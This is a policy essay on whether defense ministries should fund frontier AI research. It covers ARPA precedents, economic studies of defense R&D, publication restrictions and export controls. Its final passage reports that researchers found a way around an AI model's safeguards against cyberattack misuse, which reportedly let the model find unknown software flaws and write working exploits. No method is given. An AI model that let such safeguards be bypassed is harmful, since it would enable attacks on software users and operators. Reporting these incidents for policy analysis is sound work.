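Licklider's office at ARPA could be generous partly because computing research had few other funders. The National Academies estimated in 1999 that federal agencies had supplied roughly 70% of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. ARPA could therefore shape a whole field by funding a few universities. No defense ministry has that kind of influence over frontier AI developers. It could fund a useful project, but it could not make a company with $122 billion in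 the bank operate like a 1960s laboratory.

The sums were also small. Project MAC's annual budget was about $25 million in today's money, roughly the price of ten hours of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter of 2026. Small programs can go a long time without anyone in parliament asking what they are for, but ARPA's AI researchers lost some of their freedom when their work merely got its own budget line. Leicht's frontier project, at $125 billion a year, would face questions about its purpose from auditors, ministers and rival services from the first day.

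DARPA's way of staffing its programs has survived better than other parts of the old system. In 2005 its program managers still came mostly from universities, companies and other agencies, stayed for four to six years, and could start or stop projects quickly. The hearing record contrasts this with the NSF's peer review, which takes in more opinions but tends to be more cautious. A defense ministry could hire such managers today, but it would find it harder to give them the authority Licklider had, especially over a large budget.

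Many universities, however, cannot afford the computing they need. Henningsmoen's plan for shared computing centers resembles what Project MAC did with a single machine. The ARPA precedent applies fairly well to such a plan, including the possibility that the managers will change and the military will start asking what it gets for its money.

### What economists have measured

The evidence from ARPA's history is a few famous cases, and people remember the successes. Economists have tried to measure the average effect of defense research, and their results seem at first to disagree.

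In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied whether government research funding leads companies to spend more or less of their own money on research. They used data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that were about to expand anyway, so the economists used changes in defense research spending, which governments make largely for military and political reasons, to predict how much each industry would receive.

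"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government funding for research in an industry led companies to raise their own research spending by about 5% to 6%, and that productivity also improved. This is the best statistical support for the claim that defense research helps the wider economy, though an aircraft maker that spends more on research may be trying to win the next military contract.

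Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reached a less encouraging result for defense. They searched the postwar research budgets of five major US agencies, including the Pentagon, for large changes that did not seem to be responses to the economy. Using data from 1948 to 2021, they then tracked total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) over the 15 years after each change.

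For nondefense research, the effect was large but slow. An increase big enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1% raised business productivity by about 0.2%, mostly after 8 to 15 years. The December 2025 version of the paper implies a return of 140% to 210%, or roughly $1.40 to $2.10 of added output each year for each extra dollar of research capital. The result held when the economists excluded NASA, whose budget had some of the biggest swings.

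The study found no lasting productivity gain from defense research. In its main estimate, productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in funding and later fell back, but the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Military research may also take more than 15 years to reach civilian firms, as the internet did.

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that the difference arises because secrecy slows the spread of military technology and because defense money pays for a different kind of work. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar for defense research went to development, which means making or improving particular products. Increases in nondefense research funding put more into basic science, and the money for universities lasted longer.

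Their figures are also relevant to Frenken's worry that military research will squeeze out civilian research. After an increase in defense research, the government's civilian research went up too, with little sign of cuts at civilian agencies. But Congress was often willing to raise both during the Cold War, and European finance ministries with high debts may be less willing.

The third study examines a single defense program, the Air Force's part of the US Small Business Innovation Research program, which gives small firms an initial award to test an idea and a larger one to develop it. The Air Force used to prescribe narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

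*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike, so later differences were probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

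An open award raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital by 12 percentage points, in a sample where the average chance was about 7%. It also raised the chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points and of winning a further Pentagon contract outside the program by 11.4 points. Awards on prescribed topics had none of these effects, but they did make firms more likely to win another award from the same program, which suggests that some firms were coming to depend on small grants.

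Open competitions attracted younger firms, many of them in places like Silicon Valley, so the type of firm might explain the result. Howell and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They found that open awards also helped firms that had previously applied for prescribed topics, and that vaguer prescribed topics led to more patenting than specific ones. One of the four economists worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in its reform appearing successful, but comparing firms just above and below the cutoff leaves little room for favoritism.

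The study is weaker evidence about civilian benefits than it seems, because its best-known success, Anduril, makes weapons and military software. Anduril won an open award in 2019 and then at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. Investors who back such a company are not necessarily funding anything civilians will use.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Moretti and colleagues mainly measure whether companies do more research, and Fieldhouse and Mertens also find an increase at first. Each dollar of defense research capital brought up to 85 cents of private research capital after about five years, but private research later fell below what it would otherwise have been. A study of the medium term will therefore find a more favorable effect than one that covers 15 years.

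Howell and colleagues study a small, unclassified and unusually flexible part of the defense budget. That part can produce civilian benefits even if the average defense dollar, which buys development work to a military specification, does little for civilian productivity. Some disagreement remains, because Moretti and colleagues do find productivity gains. Their study covers many countries, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens cover only the United States, where military research is unusually large and may be further from civilian needs.

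None of this research covers frontier AI, and most of the funding it examined went to things like aircraft and missiles. It gives the conditional view some support, since the same service with the same reviewers got very different results when it stopped prescribing the solution. The supporters' case is weaker, because the American evidence favors giving the money to a civilian agency if a government has a free choice and wants civilian benefits.

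### Is defense money more stable?

Supporters of defense funding reply that the choice between a defense budget and a civilian one is not free, because politicians will protect the first and cut the second. The war with Iran, which the United States began on February 28, 2026, tested that prediction.

By mid-May the war had cost about $29 billion, according to the Pentagon's comptroller, and the department was paying for it from its annual operations and maintenance budget (Washington Examiner, *Military leaders say Iran war costs could lead to cuts*, 2026). That budget normally pays for things like training, fuel and repairs. Admiral Daryl Caudle, head of the Navy, told lawmakers that the 2026 budget "didn't bake in" the operation. The Navy had to limit exercises, flying hours and the training of recruits, Winkie reported for CNN in *Iran war spending drains US military budgets, triggering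 cancelled trainings, delayed maintenance*.

In June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defense (Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026)). The Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated that only about a third of the request was for the war (*War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*). By late July the Pentagon had not received any extra money, and some of its important accounts were within weeks of running out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Pentagon, sinking billions into Iran, is quickly running short on cash* (2026).

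The Pentagon then sought to take funds from a range of weapon and technology programs and spend them on operating and personnel costs (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B*, 2026). Elaine McCusker, a former Pentagon budget official, told Breaking Defense that the department was close to the legal limit on such transfers and that, without help from Congress, it would have to put off maintenance and might have to slow modernization and procurement. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, denied that the shortage was hindering the department and said troops "have everything they need" (NOTUS's *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks*).

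AI may be more exposed to budget pressure than most technology. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says that commanders usually buy AI software from the operations and maintenance budget, so it competes with training and repairs for money. The June request had no line for such software, and the nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would gain from the extra money Lackey wants, which the article discloses. News reports confirm the squeeze on the budget but do not identify any AI contract the Pentagon canceled because of it. The department even added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal in August.

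Supporters are right about the total. During the shortage, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more than $1 trillion for the following year. The $4.3 billion transfer is tiny by comparison, but it is over five times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with frontier developers. A program the size of those agreements could disappear without visibly changing the defense budget.

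The form of the funding makes some difference. Once a government has bought the chips for a computing center, it can't easily spend that money on fuel. But the center would still need electricity, repairs and staff every year, and if those came from an operating budget, they would be among the easier things to cut. If the armed forces could also claim the machines in a war, as Henningsmoen proposes, civilian researchers might lose their computing time just as the ministry was looking for savings.

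## Whether results can be published and shared

Even if a research program keeps its money and its civilian goals, it can be of little use to civilians who can't see the results. American defense contracts can restrict the sharing of results in at least five ways, though most university research is exempt from most of them. The exemption followed a dispute in the early 1980s over a Pentagon chip program that resembles defense-funded AI quite closely.

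Openness covers papers, code and data, model weights, and participation, and a funder can restrict any one of these without restricting the others. Papers explain what researchers did. Code and data let other people check the work and build on it. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, let anyone with enough computing power run the model and change it. Participation means who may join the project, and the question is usually whether foreign students and staff can work on it.

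A defense ministry is likely to be most cautious about releasing weights, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a separate drawback of releasing a model. Papers carry less risk, since few readers could afford to repeat a frontier model's training. A defense-funded project could therefore publish papers regularly and still keep its model from civilians.

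### Five ways to restrict results

Classification is the strictest limit on publication and sharing, because only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may see classified information. Outside a few fields such as nuclear technology, the government can classify information only if it owns or controls it, or if the information comes from work done by or for the government, as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) explains. A defense contract creates that connection to the government, which a company's privately funded research normally lacks.

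Controlled unclassified information is material, such as technical data about a weapon, that is not secret but that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Contractors must keep it on secured computers and limit who sees it.

Prepublication review lets the funder see a release in advance and delay or forbid it. Distribution statements are labels on technical documents. Statement A allows public release, while the others limit a document to certain readers, such as federal agencies or Pentagon contractors.

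The patent office can also issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. These orders don't depend on who paid for the work, and they are rare. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications from 2005 to 2015, or about one in 5,000.

Several of these restrictions fall away if the Pentagon agrees that the work is fundamental research.

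| Restriction | If the work is fundamental research |
|---|---|
| Classification | Still possible, and meant to be the main means of control |
| Controlled unclassified information | Falls away, because by definition the work contains none |
| Prepublication review | Falls away once the contracting officer agrees in writing |
| Distribution statements | Normally Statement A, public release |
| Secrecy order on a patent application | Still possible |

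### What the standard clause says

Prepublication review usually comes from a clause in the Pentagon's contracting rules, the DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016). It forbids a contractor to release "any unclassified information, regardless of medium" about any part of the contract or any related program. That wording covers code, datasets and weights as well as papers. It might even cover work the Pentagon did not pay for, if an official considered it part of a related program.

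A contractor can release information that is already public, or ask for written approval at least 10 business days before release. The clause sets no deadline for the official's reply, and the contractor cannot treat silence as consent. Contractors must put the same clause in their subcontracts. A subcontractor, such as a university laboratory working for an AI company on a Pentagon project, must send its request through the main contractor.

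The third exception is for fundamental research. The project must involve no controlled information, the Pentagon and the researchers must have planned and negotiated it on that basis, and the contracting officer, not the researchers, must determine in writing that it qualifies.

Companies benefit much less than universities because the official definition of fundamental research excludes industrial development, design and production. A professor's paper on how models learn would normally qualify as fundamental research, but a model that a frontier developer builds for the Pentagon normally would not.

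The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements with frontier developers fall outside the standard procurement rules, so the clause does not apply to them automatically, but the two sides can still include it. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, a document from the defense manufacturer Textron Systems, includes the clause with "contract" changed to "agreement" and the restrictions largely unchanged.

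### The chip program

In 1980 the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program, as commercial chip technology was starting to outpace the government's own efforts. It was the decade's largest government-funded semiconductor research effort, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). As with AI now, the Pentagon was paying for research in a fast-moving field whose products had large civilian markets.

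Congress had decided that VHSIC was sensitive enough to fall under the export rules for military items. In December 1980 the program's director, Larry Sumney, sent contractors a memo about reviewing papers on how to make and use the chips. Basic research was generally exempt from these rules, but the memo's last paragraph said the program office preferred that "only US citizens participate" even in basic research, Physics Today reported. About a third of first-year physics graduate students in the US that year were foreign citizens.

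In February 1981, the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to the secretaries of commerce, state and defense. According to the National Academies' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982), they feared that officials were starting to apply export rules to ordinary teaching. Applied this way, the rules would prevent professors from lecturing on controlled subjects with foreign students in the room and laboratories from employing foreign researchers.

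The memo assumed that officials could separate basic research from chip design, manufacturing methods and software. The presidents replied that no engineering course useful to industry could separate them. They wrote that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole program, but that this would be self-defeating. Most universities refused classified work, so their scientists would change fields, and industry would lose the graduates they trained. The presidents suggested that the Pentagon keep the most sensitive parts in its own classified facilities.

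Sumney answered that the publication limits posed no threat, because all the university work so far counted as basic research. Sumney also thought academics might someday have to accept some limits, as they already did when they consulted for companies. GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* partly supports this comparison, since 94.4% of 160 institutions said they let sponsors delay publication to check for proprietary information. But a company that wants a delay is usually protecting a patent or a trade secret, and it cannot rely on criminal penalties, as the export authorities can.

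### The Corson report

The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study of the problem by a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open science. It recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met all four of these tests, as the National Academies set them out:

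- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If a technology met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would allow only mild limits. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project, but not from attending classes. It could also ask to see certain papers when researchers submitted them to a journal. It would then have 60 days to request changes but could not require them, though it would keep its power to classify the work. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed.

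The Pentagon was considering a tougher plan from the Defense Science Board, under which a university could agree in its contract to have papers reviewed. If the Pentagon found sensitive information in a paper, the authors would have to change the paper or get an export license before publishing it, even in an American journal. The National Academies pointed out that constitutional protections for speech would carry less weight because the university had accepted the terms along with the money. Defense funding can thus give a government powers over research that it would struggle to claim by law.

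Frontier AI easily meets the first two of the Corson report's four criteria for restricting research, since it is developing rapidly and has military uses. The third, that sharing the work would give a rival a significant military benefit soon, depends on the result. A much cheaper way to train models could help a rival's army, but a study of how chatbots handle small talk could not. The fourth, that rivals could not easily get the information elsewhere, is the hardest to meet because researchers in several countries work close to the frontier and some release their weights. Under these criteria, most university AI research would stay open, and the exceptions would mainly be methods known only to a few American laboratories.

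### The 1985 directive

President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, went further than Corson. It says that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control. It omits Corson's middle category of mild limits on unclassified papers. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, whichever agency pays.

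Physicists were relieved. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone but added that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its accompanying memo contained a loophole.

The text has at least two weak points. It allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which is a broad exception because export controls rest on statutes. Agencies are also supposed to decide on classification before they award a grant, but then to review their grants periodically. A team's work could therefore be classified halfway through, as Rees warned European universities.

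The directive has nevertheless lasted four decades. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001, and the Pentagon's disclosure clause still relies on it. This is good evidence for the conditional view, because the same rule protects a campus project whether the Pentagon or a civilian agency pays. But it is presidential policy, so a president could replace it without Congress's approval.

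### How officials applied it

Universities soon found that contracts often ignored the policy. Between August 2003 and February 2004, 20 universities reported every restrictive clause they found to a task force of two university associations, AAU and COGR. *Restrictions on Research Awards*, the task force's report, analyzed 138 of these clauses, of which 105 limited publication. Most of the others restricted the use of foreign nationals.

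The Pentagon's disclosure clause appeared 47 times. The universities accepted it as written in 18 cases, 16 of them at two universities. They negotiated different wording in 19 cases and turned down the award in three. The other seven cases were still under negotiation when the survey ended.

Only 19 of the 138 clauses came directly from the Pentagon, while 77 came from companies passing on Pentagon money. Companies passed down one Air Force restriction on foreigners 13 times, though no federal agency put it in a direct award. Cautious company lawyers may have copied everything from their own contracts. Civilian agencies, including the health and justice departments, were responsible for 21 clauses, so civilian money did not guarantee openness.

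The survey can't show how common these restrictions were, because the universities did not report the awards that had none. But it suggests that a good policy at the top is not enough if thousands of officials and subcontractors write the terms. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, guidance for universities and companies that work together, notes that a university that accepts such terms may also lose the exemption from export rules for fundamental research.

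A second survey in 2007 and 2008 found similar problems and helped to prompt a Pentagon memo, according to the AAU (2008). The memo, the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), told the armed services not to restrict publication or the involvement of foreign researchers in such research, "with rare exceptions". Applied research on campus could be restricted only if it was likely to reveal how military systems perform or to disclose manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defense, and only if the contract recorded the limits.

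In 2010 a further directive extended DARPA's newer, more open policy to the whole department. Lazowska (2010), in *DoD support of university research*, summarized the policy as no prepublication reviews, no export controls and no problems with foreign researchers. The disclosure clause made no exception for fundamental research and required 45 days' notice until the Department of Defense (2013) changed it by rule, 28 years after Reagan's directive.

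### The cryptography dispute

The other major argument of the period was over cryptography, the science of codes. It is a useful comparison because much of the research had civilian funding. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would give other countries codes it could not break.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the patent office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widespread protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

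The NSA also took an interest in civilian grants. Two of its officials visited the NSF in May 1977, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The NSF agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but said it would disregard any objection that came without reasons.

In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals submitted to the NSF by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later helped secure commerce on the internet. The NSA said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both researchers ask it for funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman's work anyway, but required him to let it review any potentially classifiable results and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same terms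 and negotiated different wording, and Rivest received a grant in September 1981.

This outcome supports keeping a civilian funder in the field. The NSF made some concessions, but it could overrule the NSA's objections and fund the research. If the NSA had been the only source of grants, Adleman and Rivest would have had to accept its terms or give up the projects.

Meanwhile, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's top lawyer, looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers and chose a voluntary system, in which authors could send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time and were free to ignore the agency's advice. Davida, the only dissenter, thought this might be a first step toward a compulsory system.

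The NSA reviewed about 46 papers in the first years and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well. AI researchers publish far more, so a defense ministry that tried to review every AI paper would probably cause long delays or approve most of them with little scrutiny.

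### What wartime secrecy cost

Gross measured how much secrecy slows later research by studying World War II, when the patent office made roughly one in 25 applications secret. It issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering technologies such as radar and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all those still in force on a single day in November 1945.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and linked them to patents. Gross first compared how often companies patented in each field before and after the war. Companies that had a larger share of their wartime applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mainly from small companies and those without a contract from the government's wartime research office.

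Gross also tested whether other inventors built on the secret work. Officials had chosen unusually important inventions to hide, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead compared inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time. A secrecy order on a 1940 application could last five years, but one on a 1945 application lasted only months.

Among companies without a wartime research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for differences between years and fields. Patents that officials had examined but left open showed no such difference. The loss seems to have been temporary, since the gap appeared in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded.

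Gross also searched the product catalogs of the chemical company DuPont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with about 10% of the terms from other patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The secrecy did achieve its purpose, because new words from secret patents hardly spread through books and other patents until 1945.

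Supporters of defense funding can point out that Gross found no detectable loss of citations for the government's research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and they had a customer for what they made. If the same held for AI, a defense-funded developer might do well under secrecy, while a developer without defense funding lost its market under the same rules.

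Secrecy around the MIT Radiation Laboratory's radar research ended with the war. The laboratory then published its work, to the "enormous benefit" of universities and industry at home and abroad, according to the National Academies. Nobody knows when today's rivalry over AI will end. Even a five-year delay in publication would be far more serious in AI, where models are out of date within a year or two.

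### What DARPA gave away

Military funding has also produced some of the most widely shared resources in computing. In the 1980s DARPA paid for TIMIT, recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each, with every speech sound labeled. Researchers could compare their speech recognition programs on the same recordings. In 1992 DARPA helped start the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplies language data to universities and companies, often for a fee. DARPA also backed TREC, an annual test of search methods run by a civilian standards agency.

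DARPA has paid for open tools too. It supported Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, which helped spread the internet's protocols among universities. Its XDATA program, begun in 2012, funded open-source software for analyzing large datasets. Some of the money went to the Berkeley laboratory that developed Spark, now a standard tool in industry. In 2014 the agency published a catalog of software and papers from its programs.

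DARPA also benefits from this openness. A shared test lets a program manager see which contractor's system works best, and shared tools mean DARPA doesn't have to pay several teams to write the same software. These benefits make the openness more dependable than the freedom Licklider's researchers had, which relied on a sympathetic manager.

These programs are strong evidence that military funding doesn't always bring secrecy. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the weights of a powerful model are a finished capability that anyone can use, while a recording of someone reading a sentence gives an enemy very little.

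### What defense money would add

Leading American AI companies already keep the weights of their best models private and publish little about how they train them. Defense funding would mainly change who can reverse that decision.

A company can publish an old method that has lost its commercial value, or release a model to win over developers. Under the disclosure clause, it would need an official's permission to do either, and if the Pentagon had classified the work, someone would have to declassify it first. Officials can expect blame if they approve a release that goes wrong, but they seldom hear about the research that a refusal prevented.

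Defense funding could change who works on AI models more than it changes what gets published. AI companies recruit from all over the world, and commercial secrecy does not stop a foreign engineer from working on the main model. A contract that gave only citizens access would either exclude many of these employees or force the company to run a separate team.

Secrecy about weights can still be justified, and Commey's model helps assess this by comparing how long secrecy delays adversaries and defenders. A well-funded adversary can steal a model, copy its behavior or use a foreign one, while a small organization trying to defend its computers often can't. In Commey's baseline, adversaries need about 1.05 years on average to obtain an equivalent model, and defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year of secrecy, an adversary would have a 61% chance of having one, and a defender 50%.

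Commey assumed those rates rather than measuring them. The result also leaves out petty criminals, who have few other ways to get a powerful model and would gain the most from its release. When Commey includes them and varies the other assumptions, each of four policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, is best in some cases. A defense ministry is poorly suited to weigh these effects because it would see the military benefits of secrecy much more clearly than the harm to hospitals and small companies.

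Publication restrictions would most affect civilian projects that intended to share their work. A public laboratory that planned to release its model weights might have to abandon that plan if it took money under the standard clause. If a government only counted the laboratory's funding toward its NATO pledge, the laboratory would have no defense contract and so would not be bound by the clause.

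Henningsmoen's computing centers are an easier case, because the ministry would pay only for machines. The agreement would still have to state that the users are not subcontractors and that their projects fall outside the contract. Otherwise a cautious operator might pass the disclosure clause on to every student who logged in, much as defense companies did with universities in 2003.

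## How defense money changes export status

American export rules mostly classify an item by its design and capabilities, so defense money does not usually turn what it pays for into a weapon in law. For example, a laptop that the Army buys is still classified as an ordinary laptop. But a few entries on the munitions list depend on who paid, and a project can lose an exemption that most university research relies on if its defense contract limits publication.

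### Two lists, two departments

The State Department licenses exports of items on the munitions list, which runs from firearms to military electronics. A company needs a license to send these items, or the technical data behind them, to almost any country, including most allies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the commercial export rules, which cover most other goods, software and technology. Whether an export needs a license under these rules depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS gives sensitive items a classification number with its own restrictions. Most ordinary products have no such number and can go to most countries without a license.

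Munitions controls also continue to apply after an item is exported. If a German company builds a controlled American part into its own product, it needs the State Department's permission to sell that product to a third country, however small the part. Under the commercial rules, a foreign product with little American content is often exempt.

Both systems also apply inside the United States. Under the commercial rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign. The munitions rules are stricter because they consider every citizenship a person has ever held. They would treat an engineer who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen as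 both Chinese and Canadian, while the commercial rules would treat the engineer only as Canadian. This difference could determine who may work on a model at an AI company.

Two exclusions keep most science out of both systems. Anyone may export published information, except some encryption software. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says this holds even if no journal accepts the paper.

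A project loses the research exclusion if it lets a sponsor approve its publications or accepts limits on the citizenship of its team, according to *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory. The exclusion covers only information and software, so a student's prototype may need a license even if the paper about it does not. SLAC's *Fundamental Research* adds that controlled technology used in the research stays controlled. If the Navy lends a university restricted radar data to train a model, the university must still keep the data from most foreign students.

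The munitions rules have a similar exclusion for universities, but it does not cover government-funded research when "specific access and dissemination controls" protect the results (quoted in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*).

### Entries that depend on who paid

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* (2026), the government's online edition of the list, gives the clearest support for the common belief that defense money changes an item's export status. As of July 2026, Category VIII(f) covers "Developmental aircraft funded by the Department of Defense via contract or other funding authorization", along with parts specially designed for them. Category XI(a)(7) covers "Developmental electronic equipment or systems funded by the Department of Defense", again "via contract or other funding authorization". Under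 either entry, a developmental item can be a munition because of who funded it, regardless of what it does.

Similar entries cover guns, ammunition, lasers and protective equipment, and the State Department is still adding more. The newest covers exoskeletons that the Pentagon funds under contracts dated after January 20, 2026.

Categories VIII(f) and XI(a)(7) have the same three exceptions. They don't cover an item that is already in production, one that the State Department has formally assigned to the commercial rules, or one that the contract identifies "as being developed for both civil and military applications". The exceptions don't apply if another entry on the list already covers the item.

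Defense funding has become more important to the export status of electronics. According to Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XI*, a copy of an older version of the category, XI(a)(7) used to cover experimental electronics designed or modified for military use. The State Department revised the category in a July 2014 rule (Federal Register 2014). The rule was part of a reform meant to shorten the munitions list by moving less sensitive items to Commerce, but it also made Pentagon funding a reason to list an item.

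Defense funding already affected the export status of aircraft. Deltek's *US Munitions List Category VIII* shows an older entry for aircraft "developed principally with" Pentagon money. The current entry omits "principally", so it is unclear how small a contribution would bring an aircraft under it.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI models. A language model is not an aircraft, although an autopilot model designed for a Pentagon-funded drone might be controlled along with the drone. "Electronic equipment or systems" most naturally means hardware, and the drafters named software explicitly elsewhere. Category XI(b) lists "Electronic systems, equipment or software", and Category IX(b)(4) lists software that can simulate battle management.

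The munitions rules could be read more broadly because they define a system as a combination that can include software, and they also control software directly related to a listed item. If the Pentagon paid a company to develop a shipboard computer with a model inside, the whole product could be a munition. A general-purpose model that runs on any rented server probably would not be, but a cautious developer would ask the State Department for a ruling.

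A model can also fall under the munitions list without any Pentagon money. Category XI(b) covers software specially designed for intelligence work that analyzes the electromagnetic spectrum, so a model built to interpret intercepted radio signals would probably be covered even if private investors paid for it. Several categories also include systems under development "using classified information", so for a company that trains a model on secret Pentagon files, the files are a greater export-control concern than the funding.

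Both funding entries name only the U.S. Department of Defense. Neither would apply if Canada's defense ministry paid for a model, or if Canada merely counted a civilian model toward its NATO pledge.

### One model under six sets of terms

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model that can summarize scientific papers and write code. The model has no special military features, and the laboratory uses no classified data. The table shows how the model's export status would change with the funding and its terms.

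| Payment and terms | On the munitions list? | Under the commercial rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Private money, weights kept secret | No | Yes, but usually no license needed |
| Private money, weights published | No | No |
| Unrestricted defense grant to a university that intends to publish | No | No |
| Defense contract with prepublication review | Not because of the review | Yes, until the restrictions end |
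| Defense development contract, no dual-purpose statement | Possibly, as part of an electronic system | Yes, if it is not a munition |
| The same contract with the statement | No, unless another entry covers it | Yes |

In the first case, the commercial rules apply but place few restrictions on the developer. BIS created a classification for the weights of some advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, then removed it in November 2026. Without that classification, the developer can send the weights to most countries. It still can't send them to sanctioned buyers or for prohibited military uses, and BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company, as it did with Anthropic.

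Publishing a model's weights takes it out of the commercial export rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that even the January 2025 control excluded published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published models can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Military funding alone does not make research a munition. An unrestricted defense grant changes little about a university's export status. Foreign students can still work on the model, and the university can still publish the weights and the paper.

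Prepublication review has a larger but still limited effect on export status. Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an older version of the commercial rules, listed government review "with right to withhold permission for publication" as an example of a national security control. A laboratory that accepts such a review today loses the research exclusion. Its model is then treated like the private, closed one and needs a license only if something else about it requires one, but the laboratory must start checking what it produces and who sees it. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024), the work can qualify for the exclusion again once the restrictions end.

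A product's export status can depend on a single sentence in its development contract. If the contract describes the product as being for both civil and military use, the developer can treat it as commercial. If the contract doesn't include that description and the product contains Pentagon-funded electronics, the developer may have to treat it as a munition, even if it always meant to sell the product to hospitals. The sentence is easy to write, but a small company or a university may not know to ask for it, and the Pentagon has to agree.

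The phrase "other funding authorization" seems broad enough to include prototype agreements like the four the Pentagon signed with frontier developers in 2025. Those companies sell much the same models worldwide, so they have a strong reason to insist on the statement.

These cases mostly support the conditional view, since two models with the same funder can differ in export status because of their contracts. But opponents of defense funding are right that the default is harsh, because a defense-funded developer needs a special sentence in its contract to keep its electronics off the munitions list, while a private developer doesn't.

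### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic became subject to export controls in June 2026 despite its private funding. The company had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had a more limited release, but it had extra safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to public reporting cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around these safeguards. Without the safeguards, the model could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

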